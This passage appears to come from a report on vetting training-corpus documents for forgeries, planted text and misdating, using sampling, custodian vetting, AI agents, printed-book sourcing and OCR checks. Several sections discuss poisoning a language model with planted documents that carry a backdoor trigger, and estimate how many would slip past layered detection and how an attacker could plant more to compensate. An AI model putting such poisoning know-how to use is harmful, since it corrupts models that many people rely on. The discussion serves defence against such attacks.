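Financial auditors rarely check every transaction either. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling in company audits, defines sampling as applying a procedure to only some of the items to evaluate a characteristic of the whole. A developer could likewise have an expert thoroughly examine each document in a random sample.

Say the expert examines 3,000 documents and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the corpus is faulty, the chance that *n* random documents are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the upper limit on the fault rate with 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 documents the limit is 0.0998 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. A shortcut called the "rule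 of three" divides 3 by the sample size, which here gives 0.1 percent. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators rely on it for side effects that did not occur in trials.

An upper limit of 0.1 percent on the fault rate still allows a million faults in a billion documents. It also assumes the expert recognises every fault. If the expert would miss half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent.

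Random audits are very poor at finding rare forgeries. A sample of 10,000 documents has about a 0.25 percent chance of containing at least one of the 250 forgeries. A 95 percent chance requires a sample of about 12 million documents. At half an hour each, checking them would take 6 million hours, longer than reviewing every flag from the automatic test.

Random audits work much better for common faults than for rare ones. In the pre-1424 part of Kanripo, for example, 19 percent of documents have a later editorial layer. If an expert checked 300 documents at random and found that share, the true figure would probably lie between 15 and 23 percent. The check would take about 150 hours, and the size of the collection would make almost no difference. A developer who wants a strict date cutoff could learn a lot from such an audit before spending money on training.

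An auditor can also sample where problems are most likely. The eCampusOntario textbook *Planning an IS Audit* calls this judgmental sampling and warns that the auditor's own biases can skew the result. Suppose that 100 million of the billion documents come from sites where anyone can upload a file, and that 240 of the 250 planted documents are among them. A sample of 10,000 from those sites has about a 2.4 percent chance of containing a planted document. That is nearly ten times the chance for a random sample of the same size from the whole corpus, but it is still low. The sample also gives no information about the other 900 million documents, and an attacker who knows where the auditor looks will plant documents somewhere else.

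Block sampling, another method in the textbook, takes whole groups of items instead of single ones. It suits archival material because an examiner with a whole file can compare each letter with its neighbours. The 29 forgeries at Kew were in 12 files, so anyone who found one had a good chance of finding another in the same file.

### Vetting sources instead of documents

A developer can save far more work by vetting the custodians that supply the documents, such as libraries, publishers and website owners. An examiner would find out who can add or change items, whether the custodian keeps an inventory or a list of hashes, and how its catalogue dates a long-running series. If 2,000 custodians supply 900 million of the billion documents and vetting each custodian takes 20 hours, the total is 40,000 hours, or about a sixth of a second per document.

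The disadvantage is that a mistake about one custodian affects everything it supplied, which here averages 450,000 documents. One library's cataloguing convention, for example, let late volumes into TypewriterLM's corpus. Similarly, the language model that sorted Liu's Chinese books wrongly labelled some batches by category instead of by title. A developer who wrongly rejects a custodian loses an average of 450,000 documents that may all be genuine.

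Shared errors are at least easier to correct. Once Luo and colleagues knew that the catalogue gave the first year of a series, they could look for every volume with the same problem, whereas no single rule could fix 450,000 unrelated misdatings.

Vetting custodians also cannot rule out a few planted documents in an otherwise excellent collection. The UK National Archives, for example, would have passed almost any such check in 2004. Experts could also sample each custodian's documents, but to show with 95 percent confidence that each of the 2,000 custodians has a fault rate below 0.1 percent, they would have to examine 3,000 documents from each. That comes to 6 million documents and 3 million hours of work.

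The table compares the three approaches on the same illustrative assumptions.

| Approach | Work | What it can establish | Chance of examining at least one of the 250 planted documents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 10,000 documents | 5,000 hours | How common the ordinary faults are | 0.25% | Misses anything rare |
| Risk-based sample of 10,000 documents from open sites | 5,000 hours | What kinds of fault the riskiest sources contain | 2.4% | Gives no fault rate for the rest of the corpus |
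| Vetting 2,000 custodians | 40,000 hours | Whether outsiders could have added or altered documents | None, since nobody reads the documents | One mistake affects every document from that custodian |

### A layered scheme with numbers

Because these methods fail in different ways, a developer can use a cheap one to choose which documents to check with a more expensive one. The next table shows the results of applying such a scheme to the billion documents. It keeps the earlier assumptions and adds a second automatic test, which relies on different evidence from the first, catches 90 percent of planted documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones.

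| Step | Genuine documents still under suspicion | Planted documents still under suspicion | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet 2,000 custodians and accept their documents; keep the rest for testing | 100 million | 240 | 40,000 |
| Run the original test on the rest | 1 million | 228 | – |
| Run the second test on whatever the original test flagged | 10,000 | 205 | – |
| Have people review what is left | 0 | 205, all identified | 5,100 |
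| Audit 3,000 random documents from the whole corpus | – | – | 1,500 |

The total is about 46,600 hours, less than 1 percent of the 5 million hours needed to review every flag from one test of the whole corpus. About one in 50 of the documents that reach the reviewers is planted, so they would typically find the first within about 25 hours. The random audit is meant to measure common faults, including any that the custodians' good reputations have hidden.

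Forty-five planted documents get through. Ten of these came from vetted custodians, and the two tests missed the others. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so 45 might do no harm. But an attacker who knew that 18 percent get through could plant about 1,400 to get 250 through. This would be riskier, because the reviewers would see more than a thousand documents with the same trigger.

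The result depends heavily on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If the second test also flagged 20 percent of the genuine documents that the first had wrongly flagged, reviewers would have to read 200,000 documents, which would take 100,000 hours. A developer should measure this overlap on a small batch before relying on the scheme.

### What AI agents could do in the middle

The second test in this scheme could be an AI agent that looks up names, dates and related records. *TRACE* (2026) offers some evidence on the cost. It describes an agent that searches digitised archives and returns sources a historian can inspect and cite. On a test of 1,752 historical questions in French, the agent outperformed several systems built for the purpose and cost about two cents per question.

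At that price, asking one question about each of the million flagged documents would cost $20,000. Paying people to spend half an hour on each, at an illustrative $40 an hour, would cost $20 million. Asking one question about each of the billion documents would also cost $20 million, which a large developer could afford. These are minimum figures, because a letter may contain ten facts to check and *TRACE* is designed to find sources, not to decide whether a document is forged.

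*GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) gives evidence of what a stronger agent can do. In 2022 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries came across an anonymous sketchbook at Yale that shows a journey from Montreal to the Great Lakes in 1808. Of its 84 pages, 34 have pictures, and only three of those are dated. Humphries had spent many hours trying to identify the artist when he gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, before the model's release. In 22 minutes it named the Vicomte de Chabot, a French nobleman, as the artist.

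Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) summarises how the model identified Chabot as the author. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, mentions Chabot leaving for the interior on June 6, 1808, which fits the dates in the sketchbook. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis on refugees from the French Revolution mentions Chabot's own travel diary. The model predicted that this diary would settle who made the sketchbook, but it existed only in archives, so Humphries had to order copies. The handwriting matched the sketchbook's captions. In an entry for June 18, Chabot wrote "I made a sketch" and described the view of Fort St. Joseph that appears in the sketchbook.

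The method was sound because the model did not treat its answer as proven and identified a document that could confirm or refute it. The diary was also a good exemplar because it had survived separately from the sketchbook, which Yale had bought from a bookseller in 2020. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also correctly named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but it did not find the diary, so Humphries would have had much less to check its answer against.

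He also had GPT-6.2 Astra check an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's account book against 353 page images. Over a few hours, the model tested whether quantities, prices and totals agreed, and corrected the transcription where they did not. The same check could expose an altered figure in an old ledger, unless the forger had also changed the totals to match.

At 22 minutes each, the million flagged documents would take about 370,000 hours of machine time, or roughly two weeks with 1,000 copies of the model running at once. People would still have to verify the results. In an interview with TechCrunch, reprinted in Ammon News' *OpenAI's latest model cracked a historical mystery*, Humphries said the model took 20 minutes to find the answer and he needed about three full working days to write it up.

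### How far the sketchbook case generalises

The sketchbook was the success among several attempts. Humphries told TechCrunch that the model gave only qualified guesses in answer to some of his other questions about authorship. A qualified guess is a good answer from an agent, but reviewers still have to check the document.

Some readers objected that identifying an artist is not typical of what historians do. In *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), Humphries replies that two people had already worked on the same problem, which he learned only after his first post. Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Ontario, and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing a museum exhibit. Zettek later found the diary too, but they had not published their findings. Their work shows that this was a real research problem and independently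 supports the answer. It also contradicts Humphries's original claim that a human was unlikely to be able to replicate what the model did, though the model was faster.

A more serious objection for a training corpus is that someone must first identify which documents to check. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) argues that current models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the evidence is fully digitised, and somebody can clearly prove or disprove the answer. A planted letter among a billion documents doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has identified it as suspect. Many ordinary letters don't meet the other two, because no second record of them survives.

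Breen also describes how GPT-6 Astra broke a German army radio message of July 1941 that had resisted decipherment. Frode Weierud, who studies the history of codes, confirmed that the two archive files the model cited were real, but could not tell where it had seen them. This hardly mattered, because a plaintext that makes sense shows that the decipherment is correct. But if an agent called a letter genuine because it matched a file nobody could locate, a reviewer would have to authenticate the letter from scratch.

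ChatGPT gave Waddington inconsistent answers about *Der Giftpilz*. One cited a reference to the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and she confirmed that the entry was real. Another, from a later session, stated with equal confidence that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Repeating each check in a fresh session would reveal some of these contradictions, at twice the price, but not the errors that a model makes every time.

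A model's omissions are harder to notice than its inventions. Checking an invented detail against the page exposes the mistake, but an omission goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. Jesús Sanjurjo leads a project that uses a model to read the registers of Havana's royal prison, twelve volumes with tens of thousands of pages. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo 2026) reports that the model's typical error is to omit something, such as a note in the margin or the line recording a prisoner's death. Such omissions matter to an examiner of forgeries, because a note in the margin may be the only sign that somebody questioned the document a century ago.

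The Havana project has each page read twice, independently. It records a confidence level for each field, separates what the model read from what it inferred, and logs every correction. People make any decision that would change what the record means. A developer could require the same of an agent that checks documents, so that a reviewer can see which facts it looked up, where it found them, and what it assumed.

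*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (April 2026) compared leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on questions about China's imperial examinations. The models were competitive at historical reasoning but far behind historians with reference books at explaining terms and answering factual questions. The paper predates GPT-6 and its successors, so the gap may have narrowed. But an authenticator most needs to get names, offices and dates right, and an agent that can consult reference works should do better than a model working from memory.

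Cheaper checking also does not change the base rate, the share of documents that are planted. If an agent wrongly rejected one genuine document in 10,000, it would reject 100,000 in a corpus of a billion, about 400 for every planted document. An agent is more useful late in a layered scheme, where other methods have already raised the base rate and a person will see its evidence.

### The forger's share of the savings

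A forger can use the same agents, for example to make the totals in a false ledger add up, and he has far fewer documents to check. At 22 minutes per document, an agent could research all 250 of his forgeries in about 92 hours of machine time. Asking ten questions about each would cost him $50 at the price in *TRACE*.

An agent could also help a forger choose what to forge. If it can connect Frobisher's diary with a footnote in a thesis on French refugees, it can find a gap in the records where a new letter would fit. A forged letter from Chabot, dated Fort St. Joseph, June 1808, could agree with every digitised source on the journey. As plain text, it would have no handwriting to compare.

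The forger would still have trouble with sources he could not search or change. The letter might contradict a page of the diary that nobody has put online, and an examiner who ordered a copy from the archive, as Humphries did, could find the contradiction. The forger would also need to explain where the letter had been since 1808.

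## How far paper archives and old printed books can be trusted

An undigitised diary in an archive can expose a forged letter because the forger could not search the diary or change it. Some people now make a similar argument for using printed books as training data. A book printed before chatbots existed contains no chatbot text, and nobody can secretly change thousands of copies spread across libraries and homes. Both points are largely true, but printed books can contain false statements, and a model learns from a digital copy that may differ from the page.

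### The trade in books printed before 2022

The argument for training on older printed books reached a wide audience in July 2026, when 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* quoted the website of ISBNdb, a company with a large database of books. ISBNdb offered to find printed books in bulk for AI developers, and called books "dense, edited, authoritative". It gave two reasons to prefer those printed before 2022. The first was that much of the web now consists of machine-written text, and models trained on other models' output can get worse, a problem known as model collapse. The second was that some authors have begun to write text designed to sabotage any model that trains on it. According to TechSpot, ISBNdb described older books as "structurally guaranteed" to be free of AI text.

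The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* puts the case even more strongly, calling a print run from before 2022 a "fixed, human-authored record that nobody can quietly rewrite". A Soviet example offers some support for this. After the arrest of the security chief Lavrenty Beria in 1953, the publishers of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers new pages, including an article on the Bering Sea, to replace the article about him. Libraries abroad kept the old pages, and the request became notorious. The same change to a website would take a minute and might leave no trace.

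Nine days after the story appeared, ISBNdb withdrew the offer. It told 404 Media that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page was "a test of market interest". Its claims therefore advertised a service that never existed. Some were also exaggerated, such as the implication that printed books go through peer review, which most never do.

Other evidence shows that AI companies buy books in bulk. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, cites court records showing that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a bookseller who hid a tracking device in an anonymous order of about 1,000 books. The shipment travelled from California through Wisconsin to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees say they cut up and scan books. Amazon said only that it buys books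 through commercial channels to develop and improve its products and services.

Many of the books in this trade are fairly recent. Sataua reports that the company 2077AI emailed a Dutch antiquarian bookseller asking for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, without explaining what they were for. In a passage reprinted by FlowingData, a bookseller says that very large orders never included rare books without an ISBN, the identifying number that publishers have used since about 1970. The buyers may be working through a list of these numbers. If so, they can get an 1850 novel only in a modern edition, with whatever introduction and notes its publisher added.

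### Scanning that destroys the book

The fastest scanners take loose sheets, so workers cut off the book's spine. They throw the pages away after scanning. Maiberg (2026), in *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, interviewed an employee who saw colleagues toss the scanned pages of many books into one large box, making it impossible to reassemble any of them. The employee had heard that another team scanned barcodes to remove duplicates. The stock included new books, library discards, pallets of Japanese books and stapled papers once presented to the British Parliament.

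Copyright law may encourage companies to destroy the printed books that an examiner could check their scans against. The Next Web notes that a US judge approved of Anthropic's scanning partly because the company destroyed each printed original, so that one legal copy replaced another. Anthropic told Sataua that none of its programmes buys or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

An examiner loses little when a common modern book is discarded after scanning, because anyone who doubts the scan can buy another copy. The loss is greater when the discarded copy had evidence of its own, such as a library stamp showing when it was on a shelf. Scanning faults also become harder to correct. If two sheets go through the scanner together, the scan lacks two pages. A program can detect the jump in page numbers, but nobody can rescan the missing pages if the book is in a mixed box of waste paper.

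A developer could reduce the damage cheaply by keeping the page images and a random sample of whole books. Keeping one book in 1,000 from a purchase of two million would take about 50 metres of shelf. An auditor could use the sample to measure how often scanning goes wrong, but not to check a doubtful page in any other book.

Secrecy is another problem. ISBNdb promised every client a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026), and the marketplace in Maiberg's investigation kept the buyer's name from the seller. Receipts can show that a developer bought a book lawfully but not who owned it earlier, and outsiders have little reason to trust a chain of custody they cannot inspect.

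### Three meanings of "offline"

An "offline" document can be one that has never been digitised, one printed before a certain date, or one stored without a network connection. Each of these gives a different guarantee.

| Meaning of "offline" | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never digitised | No web crawler has copied it, and a forger who works only online cannot have read it | Who wrote it, when, and whether it is true |
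| Printed before a chosen date | Its wording existed by that date, if the printing date is right | Whether the named author wrote it, and whether it is true |
| Stored without a network connection | Nobody has changed it over the internet since it went into storage | What happened earlier, and what people with physical access have done |

The historian Jordan Sand teaches with the wartime diary of a Japanese schoolgirl he calls Setsuko S., which her family printed privately in 2019 and nobody has digitised. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) asked three chatbots what she had written about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944. Google's Gemini described her as a typist on the island, although she was at school in the Japanese countryside. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no widely known or verifiable source.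 Sand could recognise the inventions because he had the book. But being offline does not prove a document genuine, since the forged Hitler diaries had not been digitised either when *Stern* bought them.

A date of printing is stronger evidence, but a buyer has to establish it. The date on a copyright page is only a statement by the publisher, as Thomas Wise's pamphlets showed. With print-on-demand, a company prints each copy when a customer orders it, so a publisher can revise the file and leave the old date in place. A book marked 2019 may therefore contain text from last month. Amazon runs one of its print-on-demand operations in the same Las Vegas building where it scans books.

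An attacker could publish a book on demand, date it 2019 and wait for a buyer who takes almost any title with a barcode. Checking for an independent library record from before 2022 would make the trick much harder. The library's own copy would be better still, because a record shows only that some version of the book existed by then.

Printing removes one kind of sabotage, whatever the date. The Next Web describes authors who insert characters into their text that look normal to a person but confuse a model. OCR works from the shapes on the page, so it should read these characters as normal letters. But a poisoned passage in plain words would survive printing.

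Some books published before 2022 contain machine-written text. By 2008 Philip Parker, a professor at the business school INSEAD, had used software to compile more than 200,000 books, and in 2019 Springer Nature published a machine-generated summary of battery research. These are a tiny part of what libraries hold, and Springer labelled its book as machine-generated. A cutoff of 2018 would exclude nearly all text from modern language models, though not Parker's books.

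### How many medieval charters are forged

Forgeries are common in some groups of old documents. In his 2001 edition of Merovingian royal charters, the historian Theo Kölzer judged about two-thirds of the nearly 200 documents to be false. Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* gives figures for 164 charters attributed to Edward the Confessor, who ruled England from 1042 to 1066. Historians accept 64 as authentic, reject 44 as forged and are unsure about the other 56. The forged share is 27 percent, or 61 percent if all the doubtful ones are false too.

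In such counts, "forged" is a scholar's judgement based on several kinds of evidence. The City of Mainz's *Inventing-Deceiving-Revealing?!* describes, for example, the supposed founding charter of the Altmünster monastery. Its date refers to a King Clovis, but the first king of that name reigned too early and the other two too late. A comparison with a genuine royal charter of 688 also shows that the handwriting is from the twelfth century. The handwriting alone would be weaker evidence of forgery than it is alongside the impossible date, because an honest twelfth-century copyist could have produced it.

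Expert opinion on a document's authenticity sometimes changes. In the 1940s Philippe Lauer edited 130 charters of Charles the Simple, a West Frankish king of the early tenth century. Later research has found that seven charters he accepted are forgeries and three he suspected are genuine, so about one verdict in 13 was wrong. Another four contain interpolations. A developer who used Lauer's edition as exemplars would have trained a classifier on those mistakes.

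These percentages don't apply to modern books. Monasteries and bishoprics forged charters because a charter could win them land or income. The bishops of Worms, for example, wanted the tolls of the market town of Ladenburg, and the Merovingian and early Carolingian charters supporting their older claims there were all forged or reworked in the tenth century. Institutions also had reason to keep a forgery that supported a claim, while they could discard a genuine charter for land they had sold. Forgeries therefore probably make up a larger share of the surviving charters than of all the charters that once existed.

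A commercial publisher rarely gains anything by putting a false author or date on a novel or a chemistry textbook. Hundreds of people, including reviewers, booksellers and librarians, also see the book when it comes out. Nobody seems to have counted forgeries among printed books as historians have among charters, but the rate is presumably far lower, except among collectible first editions, sensational memoirs and political documents.

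Old forgeries can still enter a corpus inside genuine books. Nineteenth-century scholars printed thousands of charters, some of them false, and publishers issued the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* many times before 2022. A library can correctly confirm the publisher and date of such a book, but a developer also needs the later scholarship to label the text inside it as forged.

### Genuine documents with false contents

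Much of what is wrong in old books and archives appears in genuine documents. Setsuko wrote her diary as school homework in August 1944, more than a month after the fighting on Saipan had ended. In the entry that Sand teaches, she repeated a Japanese newspaper's version of American reports that civilians had killed themselves rather than surrender. An American magazine writer had sensationalized the suicides, and the Japanese press then exaggerated the story further. Setsuko added her own patriotic resolve, which a teacher would have liked to read.

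The entry is good evidence of what a schoolgirl read and felt able to write. She never visited Saipan, so the entry is poor evidence of what happened there. It also does not independently support the newspaper or the magazine story, because it depends on both.

Governments also publish falsehoods under their real names. In January 1944 a Soviet commission reported that German troops had murdered the Polish officers buried at Katyn. The Soviet secret police had shot them in 1940, and the Soviet government did not admit this until 1990. The commission did write the report on the date it bears, so the report would pass every test of authenticity. To reject its conclusion, a historian asks who wrote the report, what they stood to gain, and whether evidence from outside the Soviet government agrees.

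Superseded science is a larger problem by volume. Physics textbooks of the 1890s commonly describe the ether, a substance supposed to fill space and carry light, as an established fact. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the full Harvard collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so it must contain much science that later research overturned. These errors are consistent across books because textbook writers learned from one another. Experiments with contradictory training data suggest that models have more trouble filtering out coherent falsehoods than scattered mistakes. The developer of a historical model wants passages about the ether in the corpus, but the developer of a medical chatbot would want old books kept apart from current ones, or at least mixed with much more recent text.

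Archives also have gaps that no test of the surviving documents can fill. Waddington argues that training data is an archive, shaped by decisions about what to record, what to digitise and which institutions to trust. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain good forest management, and all four left out Indigenous methods. A newer model also left them out in March 2026.

Her example also shows that missing data is not the whole explanation. When she asked the models about the omission, they supplied the missing material, so at least some of it was in their training data. Buying more books might not have changed their first answer. Setsuko's diary is different because the text was probably not in the training data at all, and Gemini filled the gap with popular accounts of the battle, including a phrase from a soldier's diary.

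Historians can sometimes identify lost documents. Research on Charles the Simple, for example, has added four lost charters, known only from mentions in other sources, to Lauer's collection. Developers rarely keep a comparable list of documents that their corpus should contain.

### Reissues that pass as originals

A genuine old work can gain new material before it becomes training data. Waddington found the neo-Nazi edition of *Der Giftpilz* while trying to establish exactly when in 1938 the book appeared, because its timing relative to that year's events, including the November pogrom, affects how historians read it. ChatGPT first named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. In a later session it gave her a link to the Internet Archive, a large free library of digitised material, and she recognised the edition only when she opened the file.

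An examiner who tested only the main story could reasonably conclude that the edition dated from 1938. The preface shows that it is later, because it calls Streicher a martyr and he was hanged in 1946.

Some reissues have no political aim. Reprint firms photograph an old edition, including its title page, and add a modern preface. A catalogue may then record the old date, the new one, or both. Other publishers reset the text, shorten it or modernise the spelling, and these changes can run through the whole book.

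Software can easily catch some of this. An ISBN or a web address printed in a book dated 1938 proves that the copy was produced decades later. When neither appears, an examiner can compare the text with a library's copy of the first edition and look for passages that occur in only one. Deduplication software already matches copies of the same text, so listing their differences would take little extra work.

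A developer without a strict cutoff may want to keep a modern introduction, since it may correct errors in the old text or explain that the book is propaganda.

### Errors and inventions from OCR

OCR introduces errors even into a book whose edition and date are right. Levine and colleagues measured the effect by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary OCR achieved only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the text with simple pattern-matching rules raised the figure to about 70 percent. In their example from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, OCR reduced "colour" to fragments and scattered stray symbols through the sentences.

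These errors also interfere with tests of authenticity. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for Latin passages in eighteenth-century books. Models that read only the text scored more than 14 points lower on raw OCR than on a corrected version, and fell behind the best model that read the page images. OCR errors would probably also hinder searches for copied passages or for words too recent for a document's claimed date.

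Developers therefore have good reason to want better OCR. The most accurate systems are now vision-language models, which take a page image and generate its text much as a chatbot generates an answer. They guess unclear words from context, which makes them more accurate on average but also makes their mistakes read like normal text.

*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen, a vision-language model, with TrOCR, a model built for text recognition, on about 10,000 lines of English print from the early eighteenth century onwards. After training on similar material, Qwen got 0.60 percent of characters wrong and TrOCR 1.05 percent. However, Qwen sometimes modernised the spelling without marking the change. An examiner who dates a text by its spelling could then mistake a genuine book for a later one, or miss the modern spelling that would have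 exposed a forgery.

More serious inventions appeared in transcriptions of typewritten records from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages scanned from poor microfilm. It included only systems that can run on a researcher's own computer, so the results may not apply to the best commercial models. The table shows the share of characters that four of the systems got wrong.

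| System | Type | Error on the median page | Average error over all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | Vision-language | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya | Vision-language | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen did best on a typical page but failed badly on a few, sometimes omitting large parts of the text or repeating the same words. On average, it did slightly worse than DocTR, a traditional system.

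The error rates also don't show what kind of mistake each system made. Vision-language models added names to lists that were perfectly legible, and replaced one person or country with another. Where the page was unreadable, most of them wrote plausible words, although Gardella and colleagues had told them to mark such places as illegible. If a model wrote "Paraguay" for "Uruguay" on a page of 2,000 characters, the three character changes would give an error rate of only 0.15 percent, but the event would be placed in the wrong country. An invented name could do real harm in an archive that investigators use to identify victims.

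Levine and colleagues had the same problem when newer OCR systems inserted modern facts into their corpus. They are developing their own OCR system for historical text. A system trained only on old text could still invent words, but it would have no modern facts to insert.

In the meantime, developers can transcribe each page with two different systems and compare the names, dates and numbers. For one unreadable patch in the Uruguayan records, different models produced different words, so a comparison would have exposed the guesses. Gardella and colleagues think traditional and vision-language systems may fail in different places, though they say this needs more testing. When the two transcriptions disagree, someone has to check the page image.

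### What Harvard's records add

*Institutional Books 1.0* is a useful comparison with the warehouse in Las Vegas because Harvard's library kept its books. Google listed 1,075,899 volumes from the project, and Cargnelutti and colleagues retrieved files for 1,004,977. They stored each file unchanged, with its page images, and worked on copies. For the 983,004 volumes in the public release, they published the original OCR text and, where suitable, a cleaned version.

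An examiner who doubts a word in the cleaned text can use the library's barcode to trace it back through the original OCR and the page image to the book itself. If a company scanned the book and then destroyed it, the examiner must find another copy for the last step.

The dataset also separates what librarians recorded from what software guessed. Fields that the team's programs generated, such as a book's probable topic, have names beginning with "gen", so a developer can use them to sort the collection without mistaking them for a cataloguer's judgement. The team published its processing code too, so others can find which step introduced a fault and repeat the work without the fault.

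Cargnelutti and colleagues report that they could not retrieve 70,922 of the listed volumes, and they suspect that Google never scanned some of them. A developer at least knows how many volumes are missing, because there is a list to check against. Nobody would notice missing books in a collection without one.

In *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, Leppert, Cargnelutti and Brobston say the books provide "reliable, unaltered historical data". It is fair to call the data unaltered if that means an examiner can get back to the original. The records are reliable, but not everything the books say is, because a careful library will preserve a dishonest book as well as it preserves an accurate one.

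Library records can provide evidence of a book's date that its title page cannot. If a stamp shows that a library received a book in 1885, that copy was printed no later than that year. The absence of early marks can also be a clue. When Carter and Pollard investigated the supposed 1847 edition of Barrett Browning's sonnets, they found no copy with an inscription from the period, which was odd because the poet's friends should have owned copies. A developer could store acquisition dates as metadata and use them to check the dates in the catalogue.

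### How well old paper protects against each kind of falsity

The judgements in the table assume that a developer has confirmed each book's printing date from an independent library record and kept the page images. Without those two precautions, the protection against planted, misdated and machine-written text is much weaker.

| Kind of falsity | Protection from books printed before 2022 | What can still go wrong |
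|---|---|---|
| Forged outright | Moderate. Forgery is probably rare among ordinary commercial books, but common among some kinds of medieval charter | Genuine books reprint old forgeries, and collectible or political documents tempt forgers |
| Planted | Strong against text aimed at language models, because few people had a reason to write it | Someone can add text to the digital files, and visitors can plant papers in an archive |
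| Altered or interpolated | Strong for the printed copies, weak for the digital text | Reissues add prefaces and notes, and OCR systems insert or replace words |
| Misdated | Moderate. A library's acquisition date limits how late a copy can be | Catalogues may give a reprint its original date, or a late volume the first year of its series |
| Machine-written but presented as human | Very strong, and stronger still with a cutoff of 2018 | A few earlier books came from software, and vision-language OCR can add machine-written passages |
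| Authentic but untrue | None | Propaganda, official lies and superseded science all pass tests of authenticity |

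## Handling doubtful documents and testing the trained model

Most checks on a document are inconclusive. For example, an official's title looks slightly wrong, or a date predictor puts a passage thirty years too late, and no second source survives to settle the matter. The developer still has to decide what to do with the document. Testing the trained model gives the developer another chance to catch mistakes, because text that should not have been in the corpus may show up in the model's answers.

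### Five ways to handle a doubtful document

The simplest choice is to leave a doubtful document out, which loses little text when the corpus is very large. If a test wrongly flags 10 million of a billion documents, a developer can delete them unread and lose only 1 percent of the text. If the test also catches 95 percent of 250 planted documents, about 12 remain, too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues built.

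The loss may fall unevenly, though. If half of the flagged documents were in a language with only 20 million documents in the corpus, the developer would lose a quarter of the documents in that language. Small collections also have less text to spare, and Liu left 5.5 percent of the candidate books out of Lüshi-1840 because they could not be dated. Luo and colleagues kept Harvard books only if their OCR quality scores were above 92, which probably favours cleanly printed books over cheap ones. Exclusion makes most sense when the corpus has plenty of similar text and a few false documents could do serious harm.

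Cutting out a suspect passage lets a developer keep the rest of the document. This works well when the passage has clear boundaries, as with a modern introduction to an old novel. Liu's paragraph deletions removed only about 0.16 percent of the text in the books kept in the corpus. The danger is cutting too little, so a developer who finds one paragraph added later should look for the start and end of the whole addition. The removed text should be stored with a note of its position.

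A developer can also give a document less weight by showing it to the model less often. Liu did this for a different reason, to balance subjects. The training data included half of the Buddhist and Daoist canons and repeated the oldest texts up to 2.5 times. Lower weight suits faults that do harm in proportion to their share of the corpus, such as OCR noise or outdated science, but it is a poor defence against planted documents. If an attacker plants 500 documents and the developer halves their weight, the model still trains on about 250.

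Labelling keeps the whole text and records the doubt beside it, for example "date taken from the catalogue, not checked". A label in a separate metadata field takes almost no effort to add and helps anyone who examines the corpus later. It is less clear whether the label also helps the model.

Finally, a developer can remove a forgery from the training data but keep it as evidence about the forger. Archives often do this. The National Archives keeps the forgeries from Kew in their own series, with the legal status "Non record material". It arranges them by the file in which staff found each one, and the catalogue gives their starting date as "1939 (purportedly)". A developer could similarly record where each forgery was in the corpus and keep its claimed date separate from its accepted one. The developer could then use the forgeries to find others by the same person and to measure how many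 forgeries a new test misses. If they contain a trigger phrase, the developer can also try it on the finished model. The main risk is that somebody later merges the forgeries back into the training data.

### Training with the source's name attached

Language models normally train on documents without information about where they came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training. The model could use the name to predict the text, but was not trained to predict the name itself. They left the names out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with names throughout averaged only 50.3 percent on ten standard tests when the questions came without names.

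A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with both stages averaged 56.7 percent after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 percent after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. The method helped at every size Gao and colleagues tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although they only had the resources to run each experiment once.

They then replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average stayed at 56.7 percent. So the benefit seems to come from telling the model which documents belong together, and the names themselves add little. A developer who doesn't know which suppliers are reliable could therefore use an arbitrary code for each library or website. But the result also means that the higher scores are no evidence that the model learned to discount bad sources.

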